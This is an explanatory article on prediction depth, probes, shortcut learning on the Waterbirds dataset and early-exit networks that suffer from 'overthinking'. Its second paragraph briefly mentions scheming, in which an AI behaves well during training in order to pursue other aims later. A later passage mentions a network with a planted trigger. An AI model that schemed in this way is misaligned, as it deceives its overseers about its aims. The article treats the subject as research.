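# Prediction depth and shortcuts: are shortcut-based answers settled in a network's early layers?

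## What does it mean for a network to settle an answer early?

Prediction depth measures how many layers of a neural network an input must pass through before the network's final answer can be read from its internal state. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced the measure in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They found that image classifiers settle their answers to plain, typical pictures within a few layers, while their answers to mislabelled or confusing pictures can keep changing up to the last layer. A separate line of work studies shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass under them has learned a shortcut. The question here is whether a network settles its shortcut-based answers in earlier layers than its other answers.

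People ask whether shortcut-based answers are settled early partly because they want to know whether training has a speed bias, meaning a preference for quick computations over slower ones that fit the same training data. If it does, the bias should show up in shortcuts, since a shortcut seems like an answer a network could reach with little work. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) compare shortcut learning to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane", though they go on to ask what makes a solution easy for a network. Some writers on AI safety expect a speed bias to count against scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, because working out when to behave takes extra computation each time.

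### From pixels to label

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. A layer's output numbers are its activations, and one full run from input to answer is a forward pass. In *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020) write the network as a composition of L functions, where h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) is the activations after layer i and h_L is the output. This basic design produces no prediction until all L layers have run.

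*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier. It is a good example because researchers later trained it on the bird pictures below. Suppose the input is a photograph of a mallard on a lake, stored as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels, over the picture and produces a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. You can think of each number as the strength of a local pattern there, perhaps an edge or a colour contrast. A pooling step then shrinks the grid to 56 by 56.

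Sixteen blocks of three layers each follow, grouped into four stages. From stage to stage the grid gets coarser and the list of numbers at each position gets longer, until the grid is 7 by 7 with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network averages each of these numbers over the 49 positions, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into one score per class. A softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. The original network had 1,000 classes. A version that separates waterbirds from landbirds needs two, and the mallard should get the higher score for "waterbird".

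Each block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x, so its output is y = F(x) + x. A block can leave the activations nearly unchanged by making F(x) small. He and colleagues measured these corrections in networks for small images and found that the more layers a network has, the less any single layer tends to change the signal. It is therefore unsurprising that the answer in such a network takes shape some layers before the end.

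### What a probe reads

A network gives its answer only at the final layer, so researchers use probes to see what answer an earlier layer would support. A probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest kind, which multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a softmax. They trained each probe to predict the correct label without letting the probes affect the network, and they suggest thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the same machine.

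Their readings for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fall steadily with depth. The table lists them with the size of the activations at the end of each stage.

| Point in the network | Activations | Probe error on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 | 99% |
| After block 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 76% |
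| After block 13 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 31% |

A network's layers can't add information about the picture to what is already in the pixels, but they rearrange it until a very simple classifier can use it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the raw file that encodes it, printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information than the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize a lion from them.

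A probe's result also depends on the probe's design. To keep the ResNet-50 probes to a manageable size, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of activations over the whole grid. Applied to the input pixels, this would leave only three numbers, the average red, green and blue, so a 99% error there is weak evidence of what a better probe could get from the same pixels.

A more serious caution is that a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were random, and the probe error still fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. The layers made the digit easier to read even though they had learned nothing and the network could not yet give a sensible answer. So if a probe finds "water background" after the third block of a bird classifier, that information is decodable, meaning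 it is present in a convenient form. Finding out whether the later blocks rely on it requires interfering with the network and watching the output.

A network has settled an answer early when probes on its early layers already give the same label as its last layer, and the probes on all later layers agree. This definition compares the probes with the network's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

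### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds pictures

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. In their example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but dropped to chance once the shapes moved. At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The data gave no reason to prefer shape, the rule the experimenters intended. Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network, the kind that slides filters over a picture as ResNet-50 does, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut,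 so which rules are easy depends on the network as well as on the pictures.

A core feature is a cue that the designers intend the network to use and that keeps working when conditions change. A shortcut feature is a cue that works only while some accident of the data holds. Many papers call it a spurious feature, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as near-synonyms. The paper also distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Shortcuts in this sense are less predictive than the core feature but more available. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both gave information about the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller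 one predicted the label better. The same effect may partly explain why networks rely on image backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object in front.

The standard dataset for studying background shortcuts is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from an existing collection of bird species and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. Then they cut each bird out and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Bird type is the core feature, and the background is the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

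Those 56, together with the landbirds over water, are the conflicting examples, pictures whose shortcut points to the wrong label. Research in this field relies heavily on them. When a mallard floats on a lake, the bird and the background both indicate "waterbird", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. If the mallard is in a bamboo forest, the two cues disagree. For this reason Sagawa and colleagues split the landbirds and the waterbirds evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the network's accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background.

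Their ResNet-50, pretrained on other photographs, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures after 300 epochs (passes through the training set). On test pictures it averaged 97.3%, with the four groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% in the worst group. After one epoch, the average was 93.8% and the worst group was at 6.7%. Guessing between the two labels would get about half right, so something was steering the network to the wrong label in that group. Reliance on the background explains both figures better than a habit of answering "landbird" does. Such a habit is possible, since roughly three quarters of the training pictures are landbirds, but it would give an average of only about 77%.

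Some direct evidence suggests that the background is the easier of the two cues. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023), a classifier trained to name the background made fewer errors on new Waterbirds pictures than one trained to name the bird type. According to *AIM* (2025), researchers also use a harsher version of the dataset in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. With no conflicting examples, nothing in the training data favors the bird over the background.

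### Few layers, few training steps, few operations

Calling the Waterbirds background an "early" or "cheap" cue could mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse. Probes on shallow layers might already give the answer the background suggests, the network might come to rely on the background within its first few training steps, or telling water from forest might take few arithmetic operations. Sagawa and colleagues' one-epoch result is evidence only about the training steps, and doesn't show which layers produce the answer.

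The number of layers is a poor guide to how much computation different networks need. Kaiming He and colleagues count 3.6 billion multiply-and-add operations for their 34-layer network and 3.8 billion for ResNet-50, so the 16 extra layers add only about 5%. The 50-layer design limits the increase by squeezing its activations into fewer channels before each computationally heavy filter and widening them again afterwards. Their 152-layer network needs 11.3 billion operations, while the older 19-layer VGG-19 needs 19.6 billion. Knowing that an answer is settled in layer ten therefore tells us little about how much computation it took unless we also know which network produced it.

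Within one ResNet, depth tracks computation much more closely. Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever they halved the grid's height and width so that each layer would take about the same time, so a quarter of the blocks does roughly a quarter of the arithmetic. Settling an answer early still doesn't save computation by itself, because an ordinary forward pass runs every layer on every picture. If a probe could read "waterbird" from the mallard photograph after block four, the network would still carry out all 3.8 billion operations before giving its answer. To save computation, engineers have to attach an output to the middle of the network and let easy inputs stop there, which is the early-exit design that Scardapane and colleagues survey. The usual training objective, as they write it out, penalises wrong predictions and has no term for the amount of computation.

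Layers and training steps are harder to distinguish, because they tend to go together. Baldock and colleagues call the number of layers a network needs to settle its answer a computational view of an example's difficulty, and the training step after which that answer stops changing a learning view. Across their networks, examples settled in earlier layers were, on average, also settled earlier in training. The random digit network is an extreme exception, since its later activations were more readable than its earlier ones before any training.

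In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one epoch and then fitted a linear probe to each layer. The probes on the early layers misclassified nearly all of the examples whose background conflicted with the bird, but the error at the final layer was much lower. One pass through the data was therefore enough for this network to learn something about birds that overrode the background, and that knowledge was readable only in the deeper layers. How much the error falls in the later layers after one epoch must depend on the set-up, because Sagawa and colleagues' larger network still misclassified more than 90% of its worst group at that stage.

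## How is prediction depth measured, and what does it track?

Baldock and colleagues measure prediction depth with nearest-neighbour classifiers as probes. To build the probe for layer 4, you run all the training pictures through the trained network and store their activations after that layer. To classify the mallard on the lake, you run its picture through the network and find the 30 training pictures whose stored activations are closest to the mallard's. The probe's answer is the most common label among those 30, so if 22 of them are waterbirds, the answer is "waterbird". You repeat this at each chosen layer, from the raw pixels, which count as layer 0, to the softmax probabilities.

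The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this probe and all later ones give the network's own final answer. Suppose the probes for some picture give these answers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's answer | land | water | land | land | water | water | water |

If the network's final answer is "water", the depth is 4. The probe at layer 1 also gave "water", but layers 2 and 3 went back to "land", so layer 1 doesn't count. If the picture shows a landbird, the network is wrong but the depth is still 4. A picture has depth 0 if all the probes, including the one on the pixels, give the final answer. For fewer than one picture in 10,000, the last probe disagreed with the network, and Baldock and colleagues assigned no depth.

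The depth numbering depends on where the probes are placed. Baldock and colleagues use VGG16 without its three dense layers, which leaves 13 filter layers. They put a probe after each of these, plus one on the pixels and one on the softmax output, so depths run from 0 to 14. In ResNet18, the probes between the pixels and the softmax output come after the first normalisation step and after each of the eight blocks, so depths run from 0 to 10 and most steps cover two filter layers. Depth 5 is therefore a different position in each network, and Baldock and colleagues rescale depths to run from 0 to 1 when they plot one architecture against another.

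### What goes with a low depth

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets. The architectures were ResNet18, VGG16 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with seven dense layers and no filters. The datasets contained small pictures: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). Each network trained on a different random 90% of the training pictures, so each picture was left out of training for about 25 of the 250. Each picture therefore has two average depths, one from the networks that trained on it and one from the networks that didn't.

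Average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, then SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, roughly the order in which a person would rank their difficulty. Within a dataset, depths correlated across random seeds and across architectures. VGG16's depths correlated more strongly with ResNet18's than with the MLP's, perhaps because VGG16 and ResNet18 both use filters.

Baldock and colleagues then asked whether networks agree on the pictures they settle early. For each picture, they took the most common answer among networks that hadn't trained on it (the consensus class) and the share of those networks that gave it (the consensus-consistency). If 15 of 25 networks answer "bird", the consensus class is "bird" and the consensus-consistency is 0.6. They found that the lower bound on consensus-consistency falls linearly as average depth increases, with a slope that depends on the dataset. Nearly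 all networks agree on a picture with a low average depth, but they may or may not agree on one with a high average depth.

The same 250 networks supplied both numbers, which could make this result circular. Baldock and colleagues also trained 25 networks on the full training set, took the depth of each test picture from one network and measured agreement among the other 24. Pictures with a low depth still had higher agreement on average, and early answers were more likely to be correct.

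Depth is also negatively correlated with two kinds of margin. The output margin is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. The input margin is the smallest change to the pixels that would change the answer, which Baldock and colleagues estimated with a linear approximation. They averaged over 25 VGG16 networks and found that, on CIFAR-10 test pictures, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin. Pictures settled early tend to have confident answers that are hard to change by altering the pixels, but depth accounts for only about half of the variation in either log margin. When Baldock and colleagues trained a network with a loss that doesn't reward large margins, its probes became accurate only in the last layers.

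These findings come from fairly weak networks. Baldock and colleagues didn't use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, and their VGG16 reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They expect the overall pattern to hold with augmentation but didn't test this.

Prediction depth may also be less distinctive than these correlations suggest. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared many scores that rank training examples by difficulty, using 40 training runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. A single component explained about 85% of the variation among the scores, and all the scores contributed to it almost equally. The scores included iteration learned but not prediction depth. Still, they argue that because nearly all difficulty scores predict one another, it is unremarkable when a new one does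 so, and they give prediction depth, introduced by Baldock and colleagues, as an example. By this argument, the correlations with margin and learning speed show that prediction depth measures difficulty, but not that it captures something about layers that other scores miss.

Kwok and colleagues also found that difficulty scores are noisy. The median picture's rank changed by 3% to 10% of the dataset between one average over five runs and another over five different runs. That is 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. If prediction depth is similarly noisy, the depth of one picture in one network is weak evidence, and averages over many pictures or many networks are more reliable. Scores also depend on the architecture. For most of the scoring methods, the scores of eight well-chosen pictures were enough to distinguish a VGG16 from a ResNet-20. So two architectures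 can produce similar rankings overall but consistently different scores for particular pictures.

### Four kinds of difficulty

A picture's prediction depth can differ a great deal depending on whether the network trained on it. If it didn't, depth measures how early in the network the picture's neighbours support the final answer, right or wrong. If it did, the final answer is normally the label the picture was given, so depth measures how early the picture sits among others with that label. Baldock and colleagues combine the two depths into four extremes, illustrated here with the CIFAR-10 birds that came closest to each one in ResNet18.

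| Depth when unseen | Depth when trained on | Kind of difficulty | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue background, taken for aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The second row matters most for shortcuts. Networks that hadn't trained on these flying birds settled early on the same wrong answer. The share of neighbours voting for the wrong class grew across the layers much as the share for the right class does with easy pictures. The same happens with mislabelled pictures. A low depth therefore means that the network reached its answer easily, but that answer can be wrong. The blue background might be acting as a shortcut here, since aeroplanes often appear against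 the sky, but so might the outline of spread wings. Baldock and colleagues didn't separate the two.

Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, found similar cases when they compared prediction depth with human judgment. They trained a VGG16 to 89.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used a version of the test set in which 51 people had labelled each picture, taking disagreement among the labels as a measure of human difficulty. Some pictures that were easy for people had a low prediction depth but were misclassified. One was a truck without its cab, which the network classified as a ship at a very low depth. Another was an aeroplane seen from the side with its wings hidden, which the network also classified as a ship. Meng and colleagues suggest that such cases can point to spurious cues, though they present this as a starting point for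 further tests.

A picture can also have low prediction depth because the training set contains very similar pictures. Meng and colleagues found such pictures, which people struggled to classify but the network got right in its early layers. The early probes were matching them to similar training pictures, even if the object itself was unclear.

### The layer-4 result

For pictures that are "ambiguous unless the label is given", early probes often give the right answer with moderate confidence, and later layers then move to a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues found that, on the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that fit this description most closely, ResNet18's final answer was right 25% of the time, while the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. Meng and colleagues saw something similar in their VGG16, where many cat pictures had mostly cats as neighbours in the inner layers, but the network's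 final answer was something else.

The selection behind the jump from 25% to 98% can't be used on new pictures. To find the 100 pictures, Baldock and colleagues needed each picture's depth in networks that had trained on it, and training on a picture requires its label, which is what the probe would be used to predict. The selection also nearly guarantees the result. A low depth in training means that the picture's early neighbours already share its label, so it makes sense that an early probe usually gives that label when the picture is unseen.

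Using the layer-4 probe for every picture wouldn't solve the problem either, because probes generally become more accurate with depth, as Alain and Bengio's results for ResNet-50 showed. A usable method would have to detect, without the label, when the later layers will turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

According to *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025), some earlier methods train networks to have lower prediction depth in the hope of better generalisation. Baldock and colleagues say that lowering depth is not enough for good accuracy.

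### Nearest neighbours or a linear probe

Baldock and colleagues tested linear probes, the obvious alternative, on VGG16 with CIFAR-10. A linear probe could separate all the training pictures by class after the first convolutional layer, so nearly every one would have a depth of 0 or 1. The measure would then no longer distinguish easy pictures from hard ones.

The likely reason is the number of activations. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 positions, and the first layer of VGG16 produces 64 numbers at each, or about 65,000. That is more than the number of training pictures, and a linear probe with so many weights can usually fit any labelling, even a random one. Baldock and colleagues also tried training the probe on half of the pictures and testing it on the other half, which removes this problem. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to fit, and its accuracy stays lower until the classes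 have formed clusters.

A nearest-neighbour probe works only if pictures of the same class lie closer together than pictures of different classes, counting all the activations at once, whereas a linear probe needs only one direction that separates the classes, even if that direction contributes little to the overall distance. A small cue, such as the shape of a beak, might therefore show up in a linear probe several layers before it affects the neighbours. A large cue, such as a forest background, could dominate the distances from the start, because it fills most of the picture and changes most of the activations. If so, part of any gap in depth between background-based and bird-based answers would come from the choice of probe. Repeating the measurement with linear probes, scored on pictures they weren't fitted to, would test this.

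Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest probe, so that any success is due to the network's activations and not to the probe, while others want the most powerful probe available, since a weak one underestimates what a layer contains. The paper treats its own measurements as relative to the decoder that produced them. Prediction depth needs the same qualification, because it is the depth at which a 30-neighbour vote settles, and a different probe of the same activations could settle at a different depth.

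*Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) suggests that the choice matters. It tested a VGG-19 and a vision transformer (ViT, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches), again on CIFAR-10. Probes fitted after removing the top one or two layers usually did better than probes on the last layer, and the size of the advantage varied with both the network and the type of probe.

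Some studies also change the measurement to save memory and computation. The first-layer activations of VGG16 for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images come to more than three billion numbers. Meng and colleagues therefore compressed the activations and used an approximate search for neighbours, while Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, built their probes from a subset of the training data. Depths from these studies aren't strictly comparable with the original ones.

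The number of neighbours seems to matter less. Baldock and colleagues tried 3, 10 and 30 with VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and found little difference in the probes' accuracy. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, while Waterbirds has two very unequal ones. Most of the Waterbirds training set is landbirds, so 30 neighbours chosen at random would almost always vote "landbird". A probe that had picked up nothing useful would then match every final answer of "landbird", and those pictures would seem to be settled at layer 0. This would not happen for pictures with a final answer of "waterbird". A fair comparison of depths on Waterbirds has to balance the classes in the vote or compare only pictures with the same final answer.

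Even with equal classes, a two-way vote can agree with the final answer by chance. Murali and colleagues reduce this problem by treating a near-even vote as invalid, which leaves some pictures with an undefined depth. They introduced the rule for networks partway through training, and they compare each probe with the later probes instead of with the network's output. For a fully trained network, the two comparisons should nearly always match, since the last probe and the output almost never differ.

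### Scoring against the true label

Prediction depth could be defined with the true label instead of the network's answer. The two are the same for training pictures that the network has fitted, so their depth would not change. But when the network gets an unseen picture wrong, the last probe will nearly always disagree with the true label, so no layer qualifies and the picture has no depth. Baldock and colleagues preferred the network's answer because one rule then covers both right and wrong predictions. The network's answer is also better for studying shortcuts, because the errors on conflicting examples are the cases of interest.

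A looser version records the first layer at which the correct answer appears, whether or not it stays. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this version for images where the correct class appears at some layer. In the worked example above, if the bird is a landbird, the looser measure gives 0 because the correct answer appears at layer 0. Prediction depth is 4 because the network switches permanently to the wrong answer at that layer.

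That paper also uses no fitted probes. It applies the network's own output layer to the activations of each earlier layer, a technique borrowed from work on language models. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) has also applied prediction depth to language models. Using the output layer avoids the question of what a probe has learned by itself. However, the output layer was trained only on the last layer's activations, so if it gives a wrong answer at layer 3, the right answer may be missing there or present in a form the output layer can't read.

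Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used both methods to address this in *When Does Depth Help?*. They studied the last 24 layers of TabPFN-3, a model that classifies rows of a data table by comparing them with labelled rows, on 272 datasets. When they fitted a separate readout to each layer, average accuracy on 72 of the datasets still rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. The mismatch between early layers and the output layer therefore can't explain all of the improvement with depth.

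### Fewer probes

Leaving out probe positions can raise or lower the measured depth. In the worked example, without the probe at layer 4, the unbroken run of "water" answers seems to start at layer 5, so the depth rises from 4 to 5. Without the probes at layers 2 and 3, the two "land" answers are missed, the run seems to start at layer 1, and the depth falls to 1. The second error is larger here, and it makes the network look as if it settled sooner than it did. This kind of error can affect any study that probes only a few layers.

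How often this matters depends on how often answers change and then change back. Gong and colleagues used the same definition as Baldock and colleagues, under the name stabilization depth, and sorted predictions by their path through the layers. In 72.2% of cases, the predicted class reached its final value early and kept it. In another 15.8%, it left the final class temporarily and returned, and a coarse set of probes could miss many of these changes. The data were tabular, so the percentages may not carry over to image classifiers. As Baldock and colleagues would predict, the predictions that changed several times were typically for ambiguous rows, whose nearest neighbour of another class was closer than their nearest neighbour of the same class.

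### What a settled answer leaves open

A network can keep processing an input after its prediction has settled, even when the prediction depth is low. Gong and colleagues found that when predictions had settled by layer 9, the activations still changed substantially in later layers, with a marked reorganisation just before the output. They also stress that depth is known only after all the layers have run, because a later layer could still change the prediction.

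A late change of answer isn't always a sign of difficulty, either. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a model revises its prediction from layer to layer. Some changes to the input increased revision near the output even though they left the underlying problem the same, so the paper uses a window of middle layers to indicate difficulty. Prediction depth includes the late layers, so a single late switch away from the final answer and back gives a picture a high depth.

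Probes also don't show which activations the network uses, and *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) describes one way to test this. At a chosen layer, the test gives one picture's activations the signs or phases of another's (the donor's) while keeping their sizes, then measures how often the final answer follows the donor. Swapping all of the activations would be uninformative, because everything after that layer depends only on them and the answer would always follow the donor. In a vision transformer, the answer followed the donor from the first block onward, but in a ResNet it rarely did so until the last few blocks, where the rate jumped, reaching 88% by the last one.

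The ResNet result means only that the signs alone don't carry the class in the early layers. Those layers may still contain information about the class, and a nearest-neighbour probe, which also uses the sizes, might give the final answer much earlier. The test and the probe can therefore place the settling point of the same network at different layers.

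## How often are later layers unnecessary or harmful?

An early-exit network stops the forward pass at the first internal classifier (an output head on an intermediate layer) that seems reliable. Such networks help estimate how many pictures need only part of a network. Unlike the probes used to measure prediction depth, internal classifiers are usually scored against the correct label.

### From BranchyNet to MSDNet

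Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added side branches to three image classifiers. Each branch has a few layers of its own and produces class probabilities. The network computes the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. If the entropy is below a threshold, the network returns the branch's answer and stops. Otherwise the image continues to the next branch. The first branch of their ResNet had a threshold of 0.3, which with ten classes and natural logarithms means about 95% probability on one class.

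On handwritten digits, 94% of test images exited a five-layer network at its only branch, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, about 66% exited an eight-layer network at the first branch, and about 41% exited a 110-layer ResNet at a branch after its second layer. With early exits, the ResNet ran 1.9 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

That 41% doesn't mean the ResNet's second layer already held the answer, because the branch adds three filter layers of its own. Teerapittayanon and colleagues also trained the branches and the main network jointly, on a weighted sum of the losses at all the outputs, which changes the early layers as well as the classifiers attached to them.

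Joint training can also make the final classifier less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added one intermediate classifier to a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and tried it at six positions. The classifier was less accurate at earlier positions, and its accuracy improved greatly just after the points where the network shrinks its grid. Adding it also reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%. They argue that early layers process fine local detail, while a label depends on the whole picture, and that a loss applied early pushes layers to discard information that later layers need.

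MSDNet keeps a coarse version of the picture at every layer and connects each layer to all the later ones, so later layers can bypass whatever an early classifier has distorted. Its early classifiers were much more accurate than the ResNet's. How early a network can answer therefore depends partly on its design, even when the pictures are the same.

### Six classifiers in one network

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used internal classifiers both to study ordinary networks and to speed them up. They placed six in each network, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total operations. Each classifier pools the activations to a grid of at most 4 by 4 and applies a single dense layer. They either froze a trained network and trained only the classifiers, which left the network's own predictions unchanged, or trained the network and its classifiers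 jointly from scratch.

A network is said to overthink when it keeps computing after an internal classifier has given the correct answer. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also correct and destructive if it is wrong.

Their main example is a frozen VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, with 59% test accuracy. The table shows where in the network test pictures first got a correct answer, and how many of those pictures the full network went on to misclassify. Shares are of the whole test set.

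| Classifier | Share of full cost | First correct here | First correct here, but final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 100% | 4% | none |
| No classifier correct | 100% | 25% | not applicable |

If every picture could stop at its first correct answer, the average computation would be 0.24 × 15% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.14 × 45% + 0.06 × 60% + 0.08 × 75% + 0.04 × 90%, plus 0.29 × 100% for the pictures that reach the end. The total is about 57% of the full network's computation, a saving of about 43%. The pictures that stopped at the first classifier tended to be typical examples of their class, while those that needed more layers were more often partly hidden or zoomed.

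Kaya and colleagues repeated the calculation with other networks and datasets and found that the ideal exits saved more computation on easier tasks.

| Dataset | Pictures with a correct answer before the end | Ideal saving | Gap between "any answer correct" and final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 73% | 4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 55% | 13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69% | 40% | 14 points |

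These shares are higher than the shares of pictures whose answers had settled, because a picture counts as soon as one internal classifier is correct, even if a later one changes the answer. For VGG-16, 71% of pictures had a correct answer before the end. This includes 16% of all pictures for which the final answer was wrong. The final answer was also correct for the other 55%, though some of these answers may have changed in between.

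Even so, 55% is most of the 59% that the network classified correctly, so an earlier layer could already support the right label for nearly all of its successes. This fits Scardapane and colleagues' observation that features from a single convolutional layer can put the right label among five guesses for over 30% of ImageNet pictures.

### Correct answers that turn wrong

VGG-16's accuracy rises from 59% to 75% if a picture counts as correct when any of the network's seven answers is correct. The extra 16 points are cases of destructive overthinking, in which an earlier answer is correct but the final one is wrong, and they make up about 39% of the network's errors. Kaya and colleagues found that an internal answer was correct in up to half of all errors across their experiments, and they saw the same pattern in a network with a planted trigger.

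They examined 46 pictures that only the first classifier labelled correctly. One shows a banana that the final classifier labelled as ice cream. A heat map of the influential regions suggested that the first classifier relied on the banana's overall shape, while the final one relied on the exposed tip. They hypothesise that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the label.

Luck could explain many of these cases. Assuming the 46 cases come from the 10,000 test pictures, the other six classifiers all failed on about 2,550 pictures, and the first classifier got 1.8% of those right. Random guessing among all 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, but random guessing among 55 plausible classes would match the first classifier's 1.8%.

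The 75% figure has the same weakness, because it counts a picture as correct if any of seven classifiers gets it right. If the classifiers make somewhat different mistakes, this will happen more often than any one of them is right, whether or not later layers do any harm. The measure doesn't work at all with two classes, because one of the seven answers must be right whenever they disagree. On Waterbirds, every misclassified picture whose answer had changed even once would count as destructive overthinking.

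A fairer test uses the same internal classifier for every picture, so that each picture gets one attempt. Kaya and colleagues report the best internal classifier in each of four frozen networks on Tiny ImageNet, and it was always the sixth. In VGG-16 it was 59.3% accurate, against 58.6% for the final layer. In the other three networks it was less accurate than the final layer, by 1.0 percentage points in MobileNet, 3.8 in ResNet-56 and 5.7 in a wide ResNet. Later layers therefore did more good than harm overall, except in the last part of VGG-16.

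The table for VGG-16 shows that far more pictures went from wrong to right between the first classifier and the final one than from right to wrong. About 3% went from right to wrong. Since the first classifier was right on 24% and the final one on 59%, about 38% must have gone from wrong to right.

Disagreement among the classifiers is still a useful warning sign. Kaya and colleagues define a confusion score that adds up the differences between the final class probabilities and those of each internal classifier. Each difference is the sum of the absolute differences across all classes, so it lies between 0 and 2. They then subtract the training set's average score and divide by its standard deviation. For VGG-16, the average score was −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 228 of the 4,135 misclassified pictures scored below the average correct prediction, while 980 had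 higher final confidence than the average correct prediction.

A high confusion score doesn't show that the later layers caused an error, because the score is also high when the early classifiers were wrong and the last layers corrected them. It therefore mostly tracks difficulty, as prediction depth does. Because the score needs the final probabilities, it can flag likely errors but can't save computation.

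### Stopping without knowing the label

The ideal saving of 43% assumes an oracle that can tell at each classifier whether the answer is correct. Kaya and colleagues call this impractical and test a realistic rule instead. A picture exits at the first classifier whose highest class probability is above a threshold, and if none is, the network returns its most confident answer. They chose thresholds on a small unlabelled set of pictures to keep the average computation within a set limit.

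On the frozen VGG-16, the oracle would reach 75% accuracy with 57% of the full computation. The confidence rule saved about a quarter of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy (58.5%, against 58.6% for the original network), but its accuracy fell to 44.2% at half the computation. With no limit on computation, the rule's best accuracy was 60.4%, which recovers less than 2 of the 16 percentage points attributed to destructive overthinking.

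The rule misses those points because the correct internal answers that later layers overturned rarely passed the confidence threshold. Their average confidence was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

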